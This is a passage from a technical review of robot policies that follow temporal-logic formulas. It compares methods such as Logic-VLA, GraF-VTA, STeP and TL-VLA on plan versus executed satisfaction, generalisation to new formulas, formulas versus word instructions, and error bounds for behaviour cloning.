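| Problems with rules, half of which change the usual plan | 53.0% | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| Problems with rules that always change the usual plan | 59.0% | 59.5% | 0.8% |

To build the last set, Xu and colleagues kept a problem only if the usual plan broke the rule and another plan satisfied it. They trained the model only on satisfying plans, but used the violating plans to choose which ones. The difference between the last two rows is about six rule-breaking plans against one, which is suggestive at best, but the difference from the first row is very large.

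Xu and colleagues then let the models generate their own plans and rewarded them based on a verifier's output. Success rose from 59–67% to 70.5–76%, depending on the model. Violations were already rare, so the improvement came mostly from fewer impossible actions. However, the verifier checks the rule only if every action in the plan is possible, so the low violation rates don't cover the many plans that failed before that check.

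*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) used a similar procedure and found more room for improvement. Averaged over four types of problem, verifier feedback cut the share of plans with violations from 4.0% to 0.5% for the larger model and from 6.5% to 2.0% for the smaller one. The feedback is on the model's own mistakes, whereas Logic-VLA's pairs come from old recordings. It therefore requires new attempts, which are easy to collect when a program can check a symbolic plan but not when a robot has to carry it out.

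*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that, for correct and secure code, adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning gave no consistent advantage and sometimes undid part of the benefit. Together with the planning results, this suggests that good demonstrations can teach a model much of what it needs when the output is text that a program can check exactly. Violating examples seem to help considerably more when a drone flies from camera images, because it has to infer the difference between satisfying and violating behaviour from continuous motion.

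### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Wang and colleagues already have most of the data for a decisive test. Of their 8,886 satisfying examples, 2,132 had no matching violation, and in many of those cases ordinary flying may have satisfied the formula anyway. One imitation policy could train on only the other 6,754, which would follow how Xu and colleagues selected their plans. It would train for as many steps as both stages of Logic-VLA combined. A second policy could train with a robustness penalty that stops at a small positive margin. A third could train on preference pairs in which both flights satisfy the formula, to check whether the violations themselves are responsible for the gain.

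All of these policies should start from the same encoder, and the main result should be the share of runs that satisfy the formula and complete the task. The test should also vary the number of satisfying flights per formula, for example 7, 70 and 700, which is feasible in a simulator. If imitation catches up at 70 flights, violating examples reduce the amount of data needed. If it is still well behind at 700, satisfying demonstrations are not enough for this kind of policy.

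## Whether planned satisfaction survives execution

Evaluations of trajectory generators such as TeLoGraF usually check whether the plan satisfies the formula, but the requirement applies to what the robot does. Satisfaction rates for plans and executed runs can differ greatly. In the maze tests of guided sampling, nearly all of *SafeDiffuser*'s plans avoided the forbidden blocks, but only about one in eight executed runs did.

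The argument for scoring plans is that the generator and the controller are separate components. A poor controller makes a good generator look bad, and a better controller can replace it later. The first quadruped trials partly support this, since the robot usually succeeded once someone had picked feasible plans.

However, a plan can also satisfy a formula in a way that no controller could reproduce. In tests by Feng and colleagues, walls made some of the maze formulas impossible to satisfy, so any plan that satisfied one must have passed through a wall or jumped. Meng and Fan write that TeLoGraF would need a safety filter or a backup policy before deployment.

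### How a satisfying plan becomes a violating run

Suppose every predicate is a distance in metres and a plan has robustness 0.2. The run will satisfy the formula if the robot always stays less than 0.2 metres from its planned position. Success@K counts any positive robustness as success, so a plan with a margin of one millimetre scores the same as one with a margin of half a metre.

A robot can also follow the planned path exactly and still violate the formula by being late. If the plan reaches A at step 19 and the deadline is step 20, a two-step delay causes a violation.

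Feedback can correct both kinds of error, but not a mistake about where things are. If the vision system places an obstacle 0.3 metres from its true position, a plan with a margin of 0.2 metres may hit it. Replanning from the same estimate repeats the mistake, and a monitor that uses this estimate still calculates positive robustness. If the robot confuses two objects, even a large margin may not help.

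According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, optimal open-loop and closed-loop control behave identically if the model is exact, the robot knows its state perfectly and nothing disturbs it. *STL-GCS* (2026) assumes that no robot will follow a plan exactly. Its controller therefore tries to keep the robot close to the planned path and inside the region that the formula currently permits. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) corrects small deviations with feedback and, after large ones, replans from the current position and time.

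### What a replanner has to remember

The current time matters because some deadlines are already running. Take the formula

F[0,20]( A ∧ F[0,10] B ),

which requires the robot to reach A within 20 steps and then B within 10 more. Suppose it reaches A at step 12 and replans at step 15. It can now satisfy the formula by reaching B within seven steps. A planner that started the formula afresh would send the robot back to A and allow it until step 35 to get there. The current camera image doesn't show that the robot has already visited A, or when.

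Control engineers dealt with this problem before learned generators existed. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) executes only the first action of each plan, then replans with the past robustness values fixed. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) likewise keeps the past values needed to decide whether the whole run satisfies the formula. DOPPLER keeps track of completed stages by rewriting the formula as the robot moves, but its LTL formulas have no deadlines to track.

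### Planning from camera images

TeLoGraF receives the exact position of every object. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these positions with images from several cameras that together cover a simulated factory floor. Its model, S-MSP, takes the images and an STL formula and outputs a sequence of positions and headings. Each zone has its own colour or shape, so the network has to learn which part of the image a name refers to. Some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and the program selects among them based on the temporal operator that applies at each step.

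The training loss combines imitation with penalties for collisions, impossible motion and low robustness. The robustness penalty stops once robustness reaches a margin γ, a kind of cap that the Logic-VLA experiments did not test. Success rose from 66.67% with γ = 0 to 71.00% with γ = 0.2, but fell to 62.00% with γ = 1.

A trajectory counted as successful if it satisfied the formula, avoided collisions and respected limits on motion. All the formulas were new, but some of the layouts were familiar.

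| Method | Familiar layout | New layouts (three sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without experts | 61.50% | 7.50%, 8.62%, 12.62% |
| S-MSP | 71.00% | 7.88%, 6.67%, 14.00% |
| S-MSP with repair | 88.00% | 13.67%, 10.82%, 23.00% |

The repair step checks the trajectory for stretches that collide, break a motion limit or have negative robustness, and searches for replacements. These checks need the positions of obstacles and zones, which the network was supposed to infer from the images.

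The fall from 71% to between 7% and 14% suggests that the model has memorised a map rather than learned to understand scenes, although Ye and colleagues argue the opposite from example trajectories. The formulas were also simpler than TeLoGraF's, with no negation, no "until" and no nested temporal operators.

### Matching predicates to image regions

Vision-TL-Action tackles the matching problem directly. Its formula graph contains object numbers but no coordinates. Each node of the graph assigns attention weights to small patches of the image, and an extra training loss encourages a predicate about object 2 to attend to the patches at object 2's centre:

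L_ground = −log( share of attention on the correct patches ).

With 20% of the attention on the correct patches, the loss is 1.61, and with 90% it is 0.11. Training needs the true object positions to calculate this loss, but the finished model doesn't.

On the Panda robot arm, this loss raised the share of predicates whose five most-attended patches included a correct one from 48.7% to 97.8%. But the correct object received more attention than its competitors only 34.1% of the time, up from 23.1%, so the model often attended to several other objects as well as the right one.

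One reason is that the images were ambiguous. In the main Panda experiments, all the targets were one colour and all the obstacles another, so nothing in the image showed which target was object 2. Liu and colleagues later gave each object number its own colour and retrained both versions under matched conditions. Success@1024 rose from 50.95% to 63.63%.

They then tested the effect of mismatching numbers and colours. Shuffling the colours in the images reduced Success@1024 on Panda from 65.89% to 45.31%, and shuffling the numbers in the formula reduced it to 46.35%. Shuffling both together restores the original match, but Success@1024 was still only 46.61%, whereas a model that had learned the match in general should have recovered.

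Drawing many samples can hide this kind of confusion. With four identical cubes, a model that guesses which is A and which is B will be right one time in twelve, so across 1,024 samples it will almost certainly guess correctly many times. In a more direct test using blank images, the model still achieved 23.44% Success@1024 on Panda, compared with 65.62% with both cameras. With a single sample and normal images, it satisfied only 3.39% of the formulas.

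All these figures are for plans generated from the first observation. In one failed maze task, the model matched 6 of 11 predicates to the right objects but produced no trajectory that satisfied the specification, so better vision alone would not be enough.

### Replanning with a memory of past frames

GraF-VTA, by the same group, adds feedback by having the robot execute a short run of actions from its plan, take new images and plan again. As in Vision-TL-Action, formula nodes and image patches attend to each other. The model then pools the two sets of features, adds the robot's state and generates a plan by flow matching.

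The model also receives an older frame. It keeps the current frame in full detail and averages the older one down to half as many patches to save computation. Liu and colleagues compared versions on 128 Panda tasks.

| Version | Success@256 | Sequential tasks | Partial-order tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-TL-Action, open loop | 50.00% | 69.23% | 41.51% |
| GraF-VTA, replanning without memory | 53.91% | 76.92% | 47.17% |
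| With an older frame in full detail | 61.72% | 76.92% | 60.38% |
| With an older frame in half detail | 62.50% | 88.46% | 56.60% |

Observation history solved 11 more tasks than replanning alone. The two kinds of memory differed by one task. Each result comes from one round of sampling, so even the 11-task gain needs repeating.

Two frames can show which way the arm is moving, which may be enough to infer its next target, but not a visit that ended before the older frame. The optional automaton input doesn't reveal such visits either, because it describes the formula's starting stage throughout the run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither input fully tracks progress through the task.

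They also executed GraF-VTA's trajectories in simulators, first in open loop and then with replanning. The table gives Success@1024.

| Environment | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.88% | 67.19% |
| Dubins | 22.66% | 64.06% |
| PointMaze | 86.72% | 91.41% |
| Panda | 48.44% | 67.97% |

Success fell slightly in AntMaze, the environment that had needed repairs. Feedback helped in the other environments, most of all in Dubins, where the robot can't move sideways to correct an error.

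In Dubins, if TeLoGraF again satisfied about 45% of new formulas, GraF-VTA's 19.53-point lead at the plan level would mean GraF-VTA had a satisfying plan for about 65% of tasks. By this rough estimate, open-loop execution would have lost nearly two-thirds of those successes, and replanning would have recovered almost all of them.

### What success in 1,024 tries can show

In closed loop, each of the 1,024 tries is a complete run from the same starting point. A planner can't compare these runs in advance, as it can compare plans, because their later actions depend on images the robot hasn't taken yet. Without an accurate simulator of the scene, the robot would have to attempt the task 1,024 times, and one collision might end the experiment.

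The Dubins comparison shows how much the number of tries matters.

| Method | 1 try | 128 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MSP, adapted | 0.78% | 7.81% | 12.50% |
| Logic-VLA, adapted | 1.56% | 14.06% | 27.34% |
| GraF-VTA | 17.19% | 51.56% | 64.06% |

The last column is most informative about failure. GraF-VTA failed every time on 46 of the 128 tasks, so its chance of success in a single run on any of them is probably below 0.3%, and more sampling is unlikely to produce a success. A success there shows only that a satisfying run is possible.

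The first column better describes a robot that acts once. GraF-VTA satisfied 22 of the 128 formulas on one try, and from a sample of that size, the true average success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 25%. Liu and colleagues could estimate this rate much more precisely from data they already have, by averaging over all 1,024 runs of each task instead of keeping the best.

GraF-VTA leads S-MSP and Logic-VLA by a wide margin even on one try, but Liu and colleagues adapted both of those methods themselves. S-MSP was designed for simpler formulas and produces one trajectory, so Liu and colleagues randomly switched off parts of its network to get varied trajectories. Logic-VLA did far better in its own drone tests, so its 1.56% here may reflect harder formulas, a poor adaptation or both. The comparison is good evidence that GraF-VTA suits this benchmark, but we can infer little from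 it about how well the other two methods work in the settings they were built for.

### Using the formula while the robot moves

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula active throughout execution. The system doesn't clone a policy from demonstrations. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, translates an instruction into an STL formula using a fixed list of predicates. The system splits the formula into subtasks and attaches to each one the requirements that must always hold.

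A conventional planner finds a path for each subtask. A controller follows the path, optimising robustness over the next 1.6 seconds and recalculating ten times a second. A monitor checks for violations and missed deadlines. When it finds one, the language model receives recent images, the robot's state and the robustness history, and writes a new plan.

On 49 simulated tasks with added requirements, STeP completed the task without a violation 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a small VLA. However, STeP had the advantage of reading the objects' positions from the simulator. A fairer baseline is a version of STeP in which the language model wrote a cost function instead of a formula. That version succeeded 20% of the time, so the formula apparently accounted for much of the difference. STeP's percentages are consistent with one run per task, which makes them far closer than Success@1024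 to what a user would experience.

The system also ran on a real UR3e robot arm, which located objects with a depth camera. It succeeded without violations more often than the cost-function version in all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

In a separate test, the robot had to close a drawer, but a ketchup bottle inside blocked it. When the deadline passed, the robustness history showed that the drawer had stopped moving while still open, which helped the language model infer that the robot should remove the bottle first. With up to three chances to replan, STeP succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the history.

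Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that a deadline more than 1.6 seconds away has little effect on the controller. The robot can wait if it is early but has limited ability to catch up if it is late. STeP is also limited to its fixed predicates and skills, whereas a cloned policy can in principle learn any motion in its data.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would test one model on one set of new formulas and measure the satisfaction rates of single plans, of those plans executed in open loop, of single closed-loop runs in simulation, and of single closed-loop runs on hardware. Comparing these rates would separate the losses caused by planning, tracking and perception. Experimenters should calculate robustness from measurements made independently of the robot's cameras, since an error in an obstacle's position could otherwise go unnoticed.

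Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) show in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that STL can be used to score physical runs. They tested six cloned bowl-pushing policies against a rule that the gripper must stay above a certain height whenever it makes contact. The robot never touched the bowl in the runs with the highest robustness, which is another reason to count task completion too.

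Starting conditions need equal care. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all 8 runs from the same starting positions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

Reliably telling a 65% satisfaction rate from a 50% one takes about 170 independent hardware runs per policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers statistical tests that can reduce this number by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient and can use finer measures than success or failure. Robustness is an obvious candidate for such a measure. If single closed-loop runs on hardware satisfy new formulas about as often as single plans do, and methods keep the same ranking, plan scores are a reasonable substitute for hardware runs. If the ranking changes, researchers should choose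 methods by their executed runs.

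## Unseen formulas, and formulas compared with instructions in words

People who use robots will keep writing formulas that weren't in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether current policies can interpret such formulas or only handle those that resemble training formulas. They also disagree about whether a formula gives a policy more information than a sentence does. These disputes are linked because the main argument for logic is that the parts of a formula keep their meaning in any arrangement, and a policy benefits from this only if it has learned what the parts mean.

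### Three kinds of held-out formula

Suppose the training set contains many formulas with the same two shapes as these:

F[0,20] A ∧ G ¬B  and  F[0,30]( C ∧ F[0,30] D ).

| What is new | Example | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | F[0,15] A ∧ G ¬B | meet a tighter deadline |
| Combination | F[0,20] C ∧ G ¬D | use familiar parts with different partners |
| Structure | F[0,30]( C ∧ F[0,30]( D ∧ F[0,30] A )) | follow a longer chain than any in training |

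New numbers are the easiest to get right by accident, since a robot's usual pace may already meet the new deadline. A new combination requires the policy to have learned each part separately. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) gives the example of a policy that has learned to achieve "a" and to achieve "b", and can therefore achieve "a and b". Earlier methods treated "a and b" as a completely separate goal. A new structure may also involve more stages than the policy has had to complete before.

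Many published tests use formulas similar to the training formulas. Wang and colleagues drew Logic-VLA's unseen formulas from the same distribution as its training formulas, and Meng and Fan tested TeLoGraF on formulas altered with extra branches that did not change the requirement.

### Longer chains of goals

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests new formula structures more directly. It compares five methods that follow LTL formulas in a grid of letters, a field of coloured zones and the workspace of a robot arm. All five methods learn online, from 15 million steps of interaction each, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies trained on a fixed dataset. But the results do show that the way a policy receives a formula affects what it can do with a new one.

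The familiar formulas put two or three goals in order, and the unfamiliar ones put four or five. The table gives success rates as familiar → unfamiliar.

| Method | What the policy receives | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | graph of the remaining formula | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| RAD-embeddings | encoding of the automaton | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
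| GCRL-LTL | subgoals chosen by a search | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| DeepLTL | encoding of a sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal only | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

GenZ-LTL, whose policy receives the least of the formula, generalises best. A program reads the formula, so the network treats a chain of five goals as five familiar tasks in a row. This supports giving the network less to interpret, but it isn't evidence that networks can interpret long formulas. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. LTL2Action also did poorly on familiar formulas, so its collapse on unseen ones may partly reflect weak training rather than a general flaw in syntax graphs.

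Splitting a formula into subgoals would be harder with STL's deadlines, since time spent on one goal may leave too little for the next. The five methods also receive the true value of every proposition from the simulator. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) reports the same dependence in its own method. When Guo, İşik and colleagues replaced distance readings with camera images, success rates fell.

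### Cloning a rule that generates policies

Another way to avoid interpreting the formula is to generate a separate policy for each new task. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) does this for families of numbered tasks. The tasks in a family share one formula and differ only in their starting positions and the regions in their predicates. In one family, a robot arm takes a tower apart, and each task is to move the next block.

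Their method, DIBS, clones a rule that turns the network weights for one task into the weights for the next:

πᵢ₊₁ = κ₀ + κ₁ ⊙ πᵢ + … + κₘ ⊙ πᵢᵐ,

where ⊙ multiplies the weights one by one. Take a network with a single weight, which is 2 for the first task. If κ₀ = 0.5, κ₁ = 1 and the other coefficients are zero, the weights for the next three tasks are 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The rule therefore provides a policy even for a task that had no training.

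Learning the coefficients takes two stages. First, a separate teacher learns each training task online by ordinary reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps its weights close to those of the previous teacher, because a single rule can't fit teachers that solve similar tasks in unrelated ways. On a drone benchmark, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with this penalty and 3 without it. Second, the program records the teachers' actions in many states, drops the states where a learned filter marks the teacher as unreliable, and fits the coefficients to the remaining actions. The cloning needs only this fixed dataset, but creating it requires training every teacher online.

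A task counts as solved if the policy satisfies the formula in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. Across all benchmarks, DIBS solved 6.19 times as many unseen tasks as an earlier method that learned the same kind of rule by reinforcement learning. A plain clone, trained on all the teachers' data together, solved none. This is a weak baseline because the clone had no explicit input identifying the task. A clone that received the task number or the formula would be a fairer comparison.

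Subramanian and colleagues tested tasks with one to five goals to complete in order. Most competing methods did worse as the tasks grew longer, while DIBS held up better, though one competing method did slightly better than DIBS on single-goal tasks. DIBS splits the formula into single-goal stages and learns a rule for each stage. It trains on tasks with the same number of goals as the test, so it doesn't learn five-goal tasks from shorter ones. The training set also always includes the first and last tasks of the family, so the unseen tasks have new numbers within a familiar range, each lying between two training tasks.

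### Replacing the instruction with a formula

Sentences can be ambiguous in ways that formulas can't. "Go to A or B and then C" could mean either of these:

F( (A ∨ B) ∧ F C )  or  F A ∨ F( B ∧ F C ).

A robot that goes to A and stops satisfies only the second formula. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) address this ambiguity by translating an instruction into several candidate formulas with plausibility scores. A more careful sentence would also remove the ambiguity, and Liu, Sun and colleagues agree that natural language can express the same requirements as logic. In practice, the choice between formulas and sentences depends on which a policy learns to follow more reliably.

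Liu, Sun and colleagues built TL-VLA, a VLA from November 2026, to find out. Its only task input is a graph of a formula such as

F[0,H]( on(cup, tray) ∧ closed(drawer) ),

which requires the cup to be on the tray while the drawer is closed, at some moment before step H. Each argument of a predicate has its own token, so the network can look for the cup and the tray separately in the camera images. If the destination changes, only one argument of the graph changes. The graph stays the same throughout a run and doesn't mark which parts are complete.

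TL-VLA starts from Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text. Because that model was not built to read formula graphs, Liu, Sun and colleagues first pretrain it on robot recordings from the training sets of all four of their benchmarks. The loss is

L = L_action + λ · L_alignment.

The first term trains the model to predict the recorded actions. The second term, whose weight λ rises to 0.1 over the first 1,000 of 50,000 updates, pulls part of the graph's representation towards the features that a frozen language model computes from the matching instructions. A separate part of the representation, which is not aligned in this way, preserves the formula's order and syntax. The pretrained model and graph encoder are then reused for each benchmark, while the layers that fuse the graph with the images and the part that generates actions are newly initialised.

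The alignment term complicates the comparison between formulas and instructions in words, because TL-VLA partly learned what formulas mean from sentences, even though it receives none at test time.

### A short formula at a time

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out chains of five subtasks, such as opening a drawer. The policies are trained in three environments and tested in a fourth. The table shows the results over 1,000 chains.

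| Pretraining on robot data | Task input | Average subtasks completed | First subtask | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | words | 3.485 | 91.8% | 48.6% |
| None | formula | 2.685 | 80.4% | 30.8% |
| Actions only | words | 3.610 | 90.6% | 53.5% |
| Actions only | formula | 3.578 | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| Actions and alignment | formula | 3.800 | 89.9% | 62.3% |

Without robot pretraining, the model did much worse with the formula than with instructions in words, probably because it had already learned English but had to learn the graphs from scratch. Pretraining on actions alone removed almost all of this difference, and with TL-VLA's full pretraining the model did better with the formula than with words.

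The table doesn't include a policy with full pretraining that uses words instead of formulas. If that policy also reached about 3.8, the result would be due to the pretraining, and the formula would add nothing. TL-VLA also keeps its pretrained graph encoder, while the actions-only version starts with a new one, so TL-VLA's lead of 0.222 subtasks could come from the alignment, the pretrained encoder or both. The 95% interval for that lead, 0.06 to 0.38, covers only variation between test runs, because Liu, Sun and colleagues trained each policy once.

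CALVIN also doesn't test policies on long formulas. The evaluator issues one subtask at a time and moves on when the simulator confirms success, so the policy receives a chain of five subtasks as five short formulas. TL-VLA did slightly worse than the actions-only version on the first subtask, but after each success it completed the next subtask in 90% to 92% of cases, against about 88% for the actions-only version. It was evidently better at continuing from wherever the last subtask had left the arm and the objects, a useful skill that has little to do with logic.

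An adapted version of Logic-VLA, which reads both a sentence and a formula, averaged 3.686 subtasks, and an adapted version of the image-based planner S-MSP averaged 1.755. Liu, Sun and colleagues note that methods with redesigned visual and action components reach 4.28 to 4.53, well above any policy in this comparison. The choice between words and formulas is apparently not the main limit on CALVIN scores.

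### Tasks a policy can complete without reading

On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, TL-VLA's pretraining raised the success rate from 91.2% to 95.8%. The best of four other policies reached 93.8%, which is ten fewer successes than TL-VLA in 500 runs. Chance could easily explain that difference.

High scores on this benchmark are also poor evidence that a policy understands its instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". One policy still succeeded in 69.4% of runs on LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), but in only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene allows several goals. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorisation. According to *RageVLA* (2026), the performance of strong models collapses under two of LIBERO-PRO's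 five changes to the tests, because the models have learned to replay trajectories.

Liu, Sun and colleagues also ran 2,519 LIBERO-10 variants with altered images and starting conditions. Pretraining raised the success rate from 66.34% to 69.23%. The formulas stayed fixed, so this measures robustness to those changes, not to new formulas.

LIBERO-Mem is more relevant because its tasks have several stages and some need an intermediate step. TL-VLA succeeded in 65.0% of 200 runs, against 45.0% for a policy that used words and had no robot pretraining. More than half of the gain came from two of the ten tasks:

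| Task | Words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two bowls, using an empty plate as temporary space | 5% | 60% |
| Rotate three bowls through an empty plate | 0% | 55% |
| Average of the other eight tasks | 56% | 67% |

Logic should help with these kinds of task because the formula lists the transfers in order. However, Liu, Sun and colleagues built the formulas from both the instructions and the benchmark's symbolic data, and they acknowledge that the instructions may leave the order implicit. The formula may have helped because it contained more information than the instructions, in which case a sentence that spelled out every transfer might help as much. The extra pretraining, which included LIBERO-Mem recordings, may also account for part of the gain.

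### New combinations on the Panda arm

The Panda benchmark, from TeLoGraF, is the only one of the four with held-out formulas. Its 128 test formulas combine operators, objects and time bounds in new ways, but all belong to four familiar families. The model receives the whole formula at once and has to choose the order where the formula leaves it partly open. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured Success@K with up to 256 trajectories per formula and updated the simulated camera images every eight actions.

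| Model | 1 sample | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, no robot pretraining | 4.17% | 16.15% | 30.21% | 36.98% |
| Formula, no robot pretraining | 14.84% | 29.17% | 43.75% | 48.44% |
| TL-VLA | 18.75% | 39.32% | 51.82% | 59.64% |

On Panda, formulas gave better results than instructions in words even without robot pretraining, the opposite of the CALVIN result. A plausible reason is that CALVIN's subtasks fit into a short sentence, while a Panda formula has several deadlines, obstacles and alternatives. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't separate the effect of the task description's form from the effect of the information in it. There was also no actions-only pretraining on Panda, so TL-VLA's lead over the other formula model may come partly from seeing more robot data.

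As with the earlier Panda model that used TeLoGraF's generator, more samples help less than the single-sample rate suggests. With an 18.75% chance on every formula, eight independent samples would give

1 − (1 − 0.1875)⁸ ≈ 81%,

but the actual figure was 39.32%, so success is concentrated in some of the formulas. At the extreme, a model that always satisfied 24 of the 128 formulas and never satisfied the rest would also score 18.75% with one sample, and more samples wouldn't help it at all. The results by family, with 256 samples, show where the difficulty lies.

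| Family | Formulas | Words | TL-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-goal | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-goal | 38 | 19.30% | 38.60% |
| Sequential | 26 | 58.97% | 87.18% |
| Partial-order | 53 | 25.79% | 52.83% |

TL-VLA improved most on the families with more logical structure, as its designers hoped, but it still failed on about three-fifths of the multi-goal formulas and nearly half of the partial-order ones, even with 256 attempts at each. A different model, GraF-VTA, also had more trouble with formulas that had more logical structure in the Dubins environment. Liu, Zheng and colleagues report that, with one closed-loop attempt, it satisfied 45% of single-goal formulas but only 9% of partial-order ones.

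A large pretrained model may not be necessary for this benchmark. GraF-VTA, which has a small image encoder and no language model, reached 62.50% on Panda with 256 samples. The two sets of 128 test formulas appear to be the same.

### Changing the formula and leaving the scene alone

A more direct test of understanding is to change what the user asks for without changing what the robot sees. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) ran this test on policies that take instructions in words, changing the target object named in the instruction. In nearly every run, the robot carried on with the original task. A policy that takes formulas could have the same fault, and its score on ordinary test tasks wouldn't reveal it.

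In the Vision-TL-Action experiments, Liu, Zheng and colleagues swapped two object numbers in the formula and measured whether the model's attention moved to the newly named object. In the clearest individual cases, the shift was almost 2. The average was 1.164 in AntMaze but only 0.317 in Panda. Without the training loss that links predicates to image regions, the Panda average was 0.019. A similar test of GraF-VTA covered 549 tasks in five environments. Attention shifted most in Linear, followed by Dubins, but the average shift was close to zero in Panda and AntMaze.

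These results suggest that some models use the object numbers in some environments. But users care about whether the robot's behaviour changes, and attention to the right object doesn't guarantee the right movement. A network can also pass the information through other routes.

### Experiments that would settle the disputes

Researchers could test whether a policy responds to the meaning of a formula by writing pairs of formulas for the same scene that differ in one element. For example, they could swap two objects, shorten a deadline or change "eventually" to "always". They could then sample one trajectory per formula and count how often the policy satisfies both formulas in a pair. If no single trajectory satisfies both, a policy that replays a memorised trajectory would usually fail one of them. Researchers could also write pairs that express the same meaning in different ways, for which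 the satisfaction rate should stay the same.

The same study should hold out numbers, combinations and structures separately. For structures, it could train on chains of up to three goals and test on chains of four, five and six. As a control, it should also give the policy the most similar training formula in place of the test formula. If this barely lowers the satisfaction rate, the policy is relying on memory.

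A fair comparison between formulas and instructions in words must give both the same information. A program could ensure this by translating every formula into an unambiguous English description that includes each object, deadline and ordering constraint. The closest existing evidence comes from the Logic-VLA drone tests, where representing a formula as a graph worked better than writing it as text, but the text was in logical notation rather than English.

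Researchers could then train policies with the graph and with the English description after each of the three kinds of pretraining in the CALVIN table, using several training seeds. The formulas could come from Panda, or from CALVIN with all five subtasks given at the start. If policies still do better with the graph when both kinds of input get full pretraining, the graph's structure helps the policy learn. If they do equally well with either, logic is still useful for checking what the robot did, but the policy could take its instructions in English.

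TL-VLA's formulas came from benchmark data, and all its tests were in simulation. On a real robot, a person or a translation program would have to write the formula, and mistakes in writing it would weaken the case for using formulas instead of words. The comparison should also include a test in which both policies start from the same request in ordinary language, with one receiving the request itself and the other a formula translated from it.

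## What a fixed dataset can guarantee

A formula has an exact meaning, but researchers disagree about whether a specification can bring formal assurance to a policy learned from recordings, or only a precise way to count its failures. Manganaris and colleagues point out that formal methods have made critical software dependable, and they hope for similar guarantees for learned robot policies. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, assume neither a model of the environment nor any particular policy structure, which rules out a formal proof, so they use test runs to bound a cloned policy's success rate.

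### How fast cloning errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on a clone's extra cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, and afterwards it may get every remaining step wrong. The extra cost is therefore at most

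T · ε · T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, a run can average up to 10 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. In some problems the number of bad steps does grow quadratically with the length of the run, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

The bound is tighter for a formula, because a run can violate it only once. Until its first mistake, the clone does what the demonstrator would do, so its violation rate exceeds the demonstrator's by at most Tε, or 10 percentage points here.

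If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the gap between the clone's performance and the demonstrator's grows only linearly. But that result uses the error rate in the states the clone itself visits. To keep that rate low, Ross and colleagues collect the demonstrator's corrections in those states, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that purely offline cloning can do better than the older analysis implied. Their result is for the usual log-likelihood loss. If a run scores 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, and the state includes the stage of the formula, their bound on the lost satisfaction rate is proportional to

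log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. The result assumes a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the candidates, and a learner that uses the same network at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone worse.

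Robots usually have continuous actions, such as joint positions, which a network almost never reproduces exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. If an error of 1 millimetre grew by 10% per step, for example, it would pass 0.2 metres after 56 steps, and a formula satisfied with a margin of 0.2 metres would no longer be guaranteed to hold. The theorem covers offline RL as well as cloning, as long as the learned policy is smooth and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the state. It describes a worst case, and the walking robot shows that not every system behaves this way.

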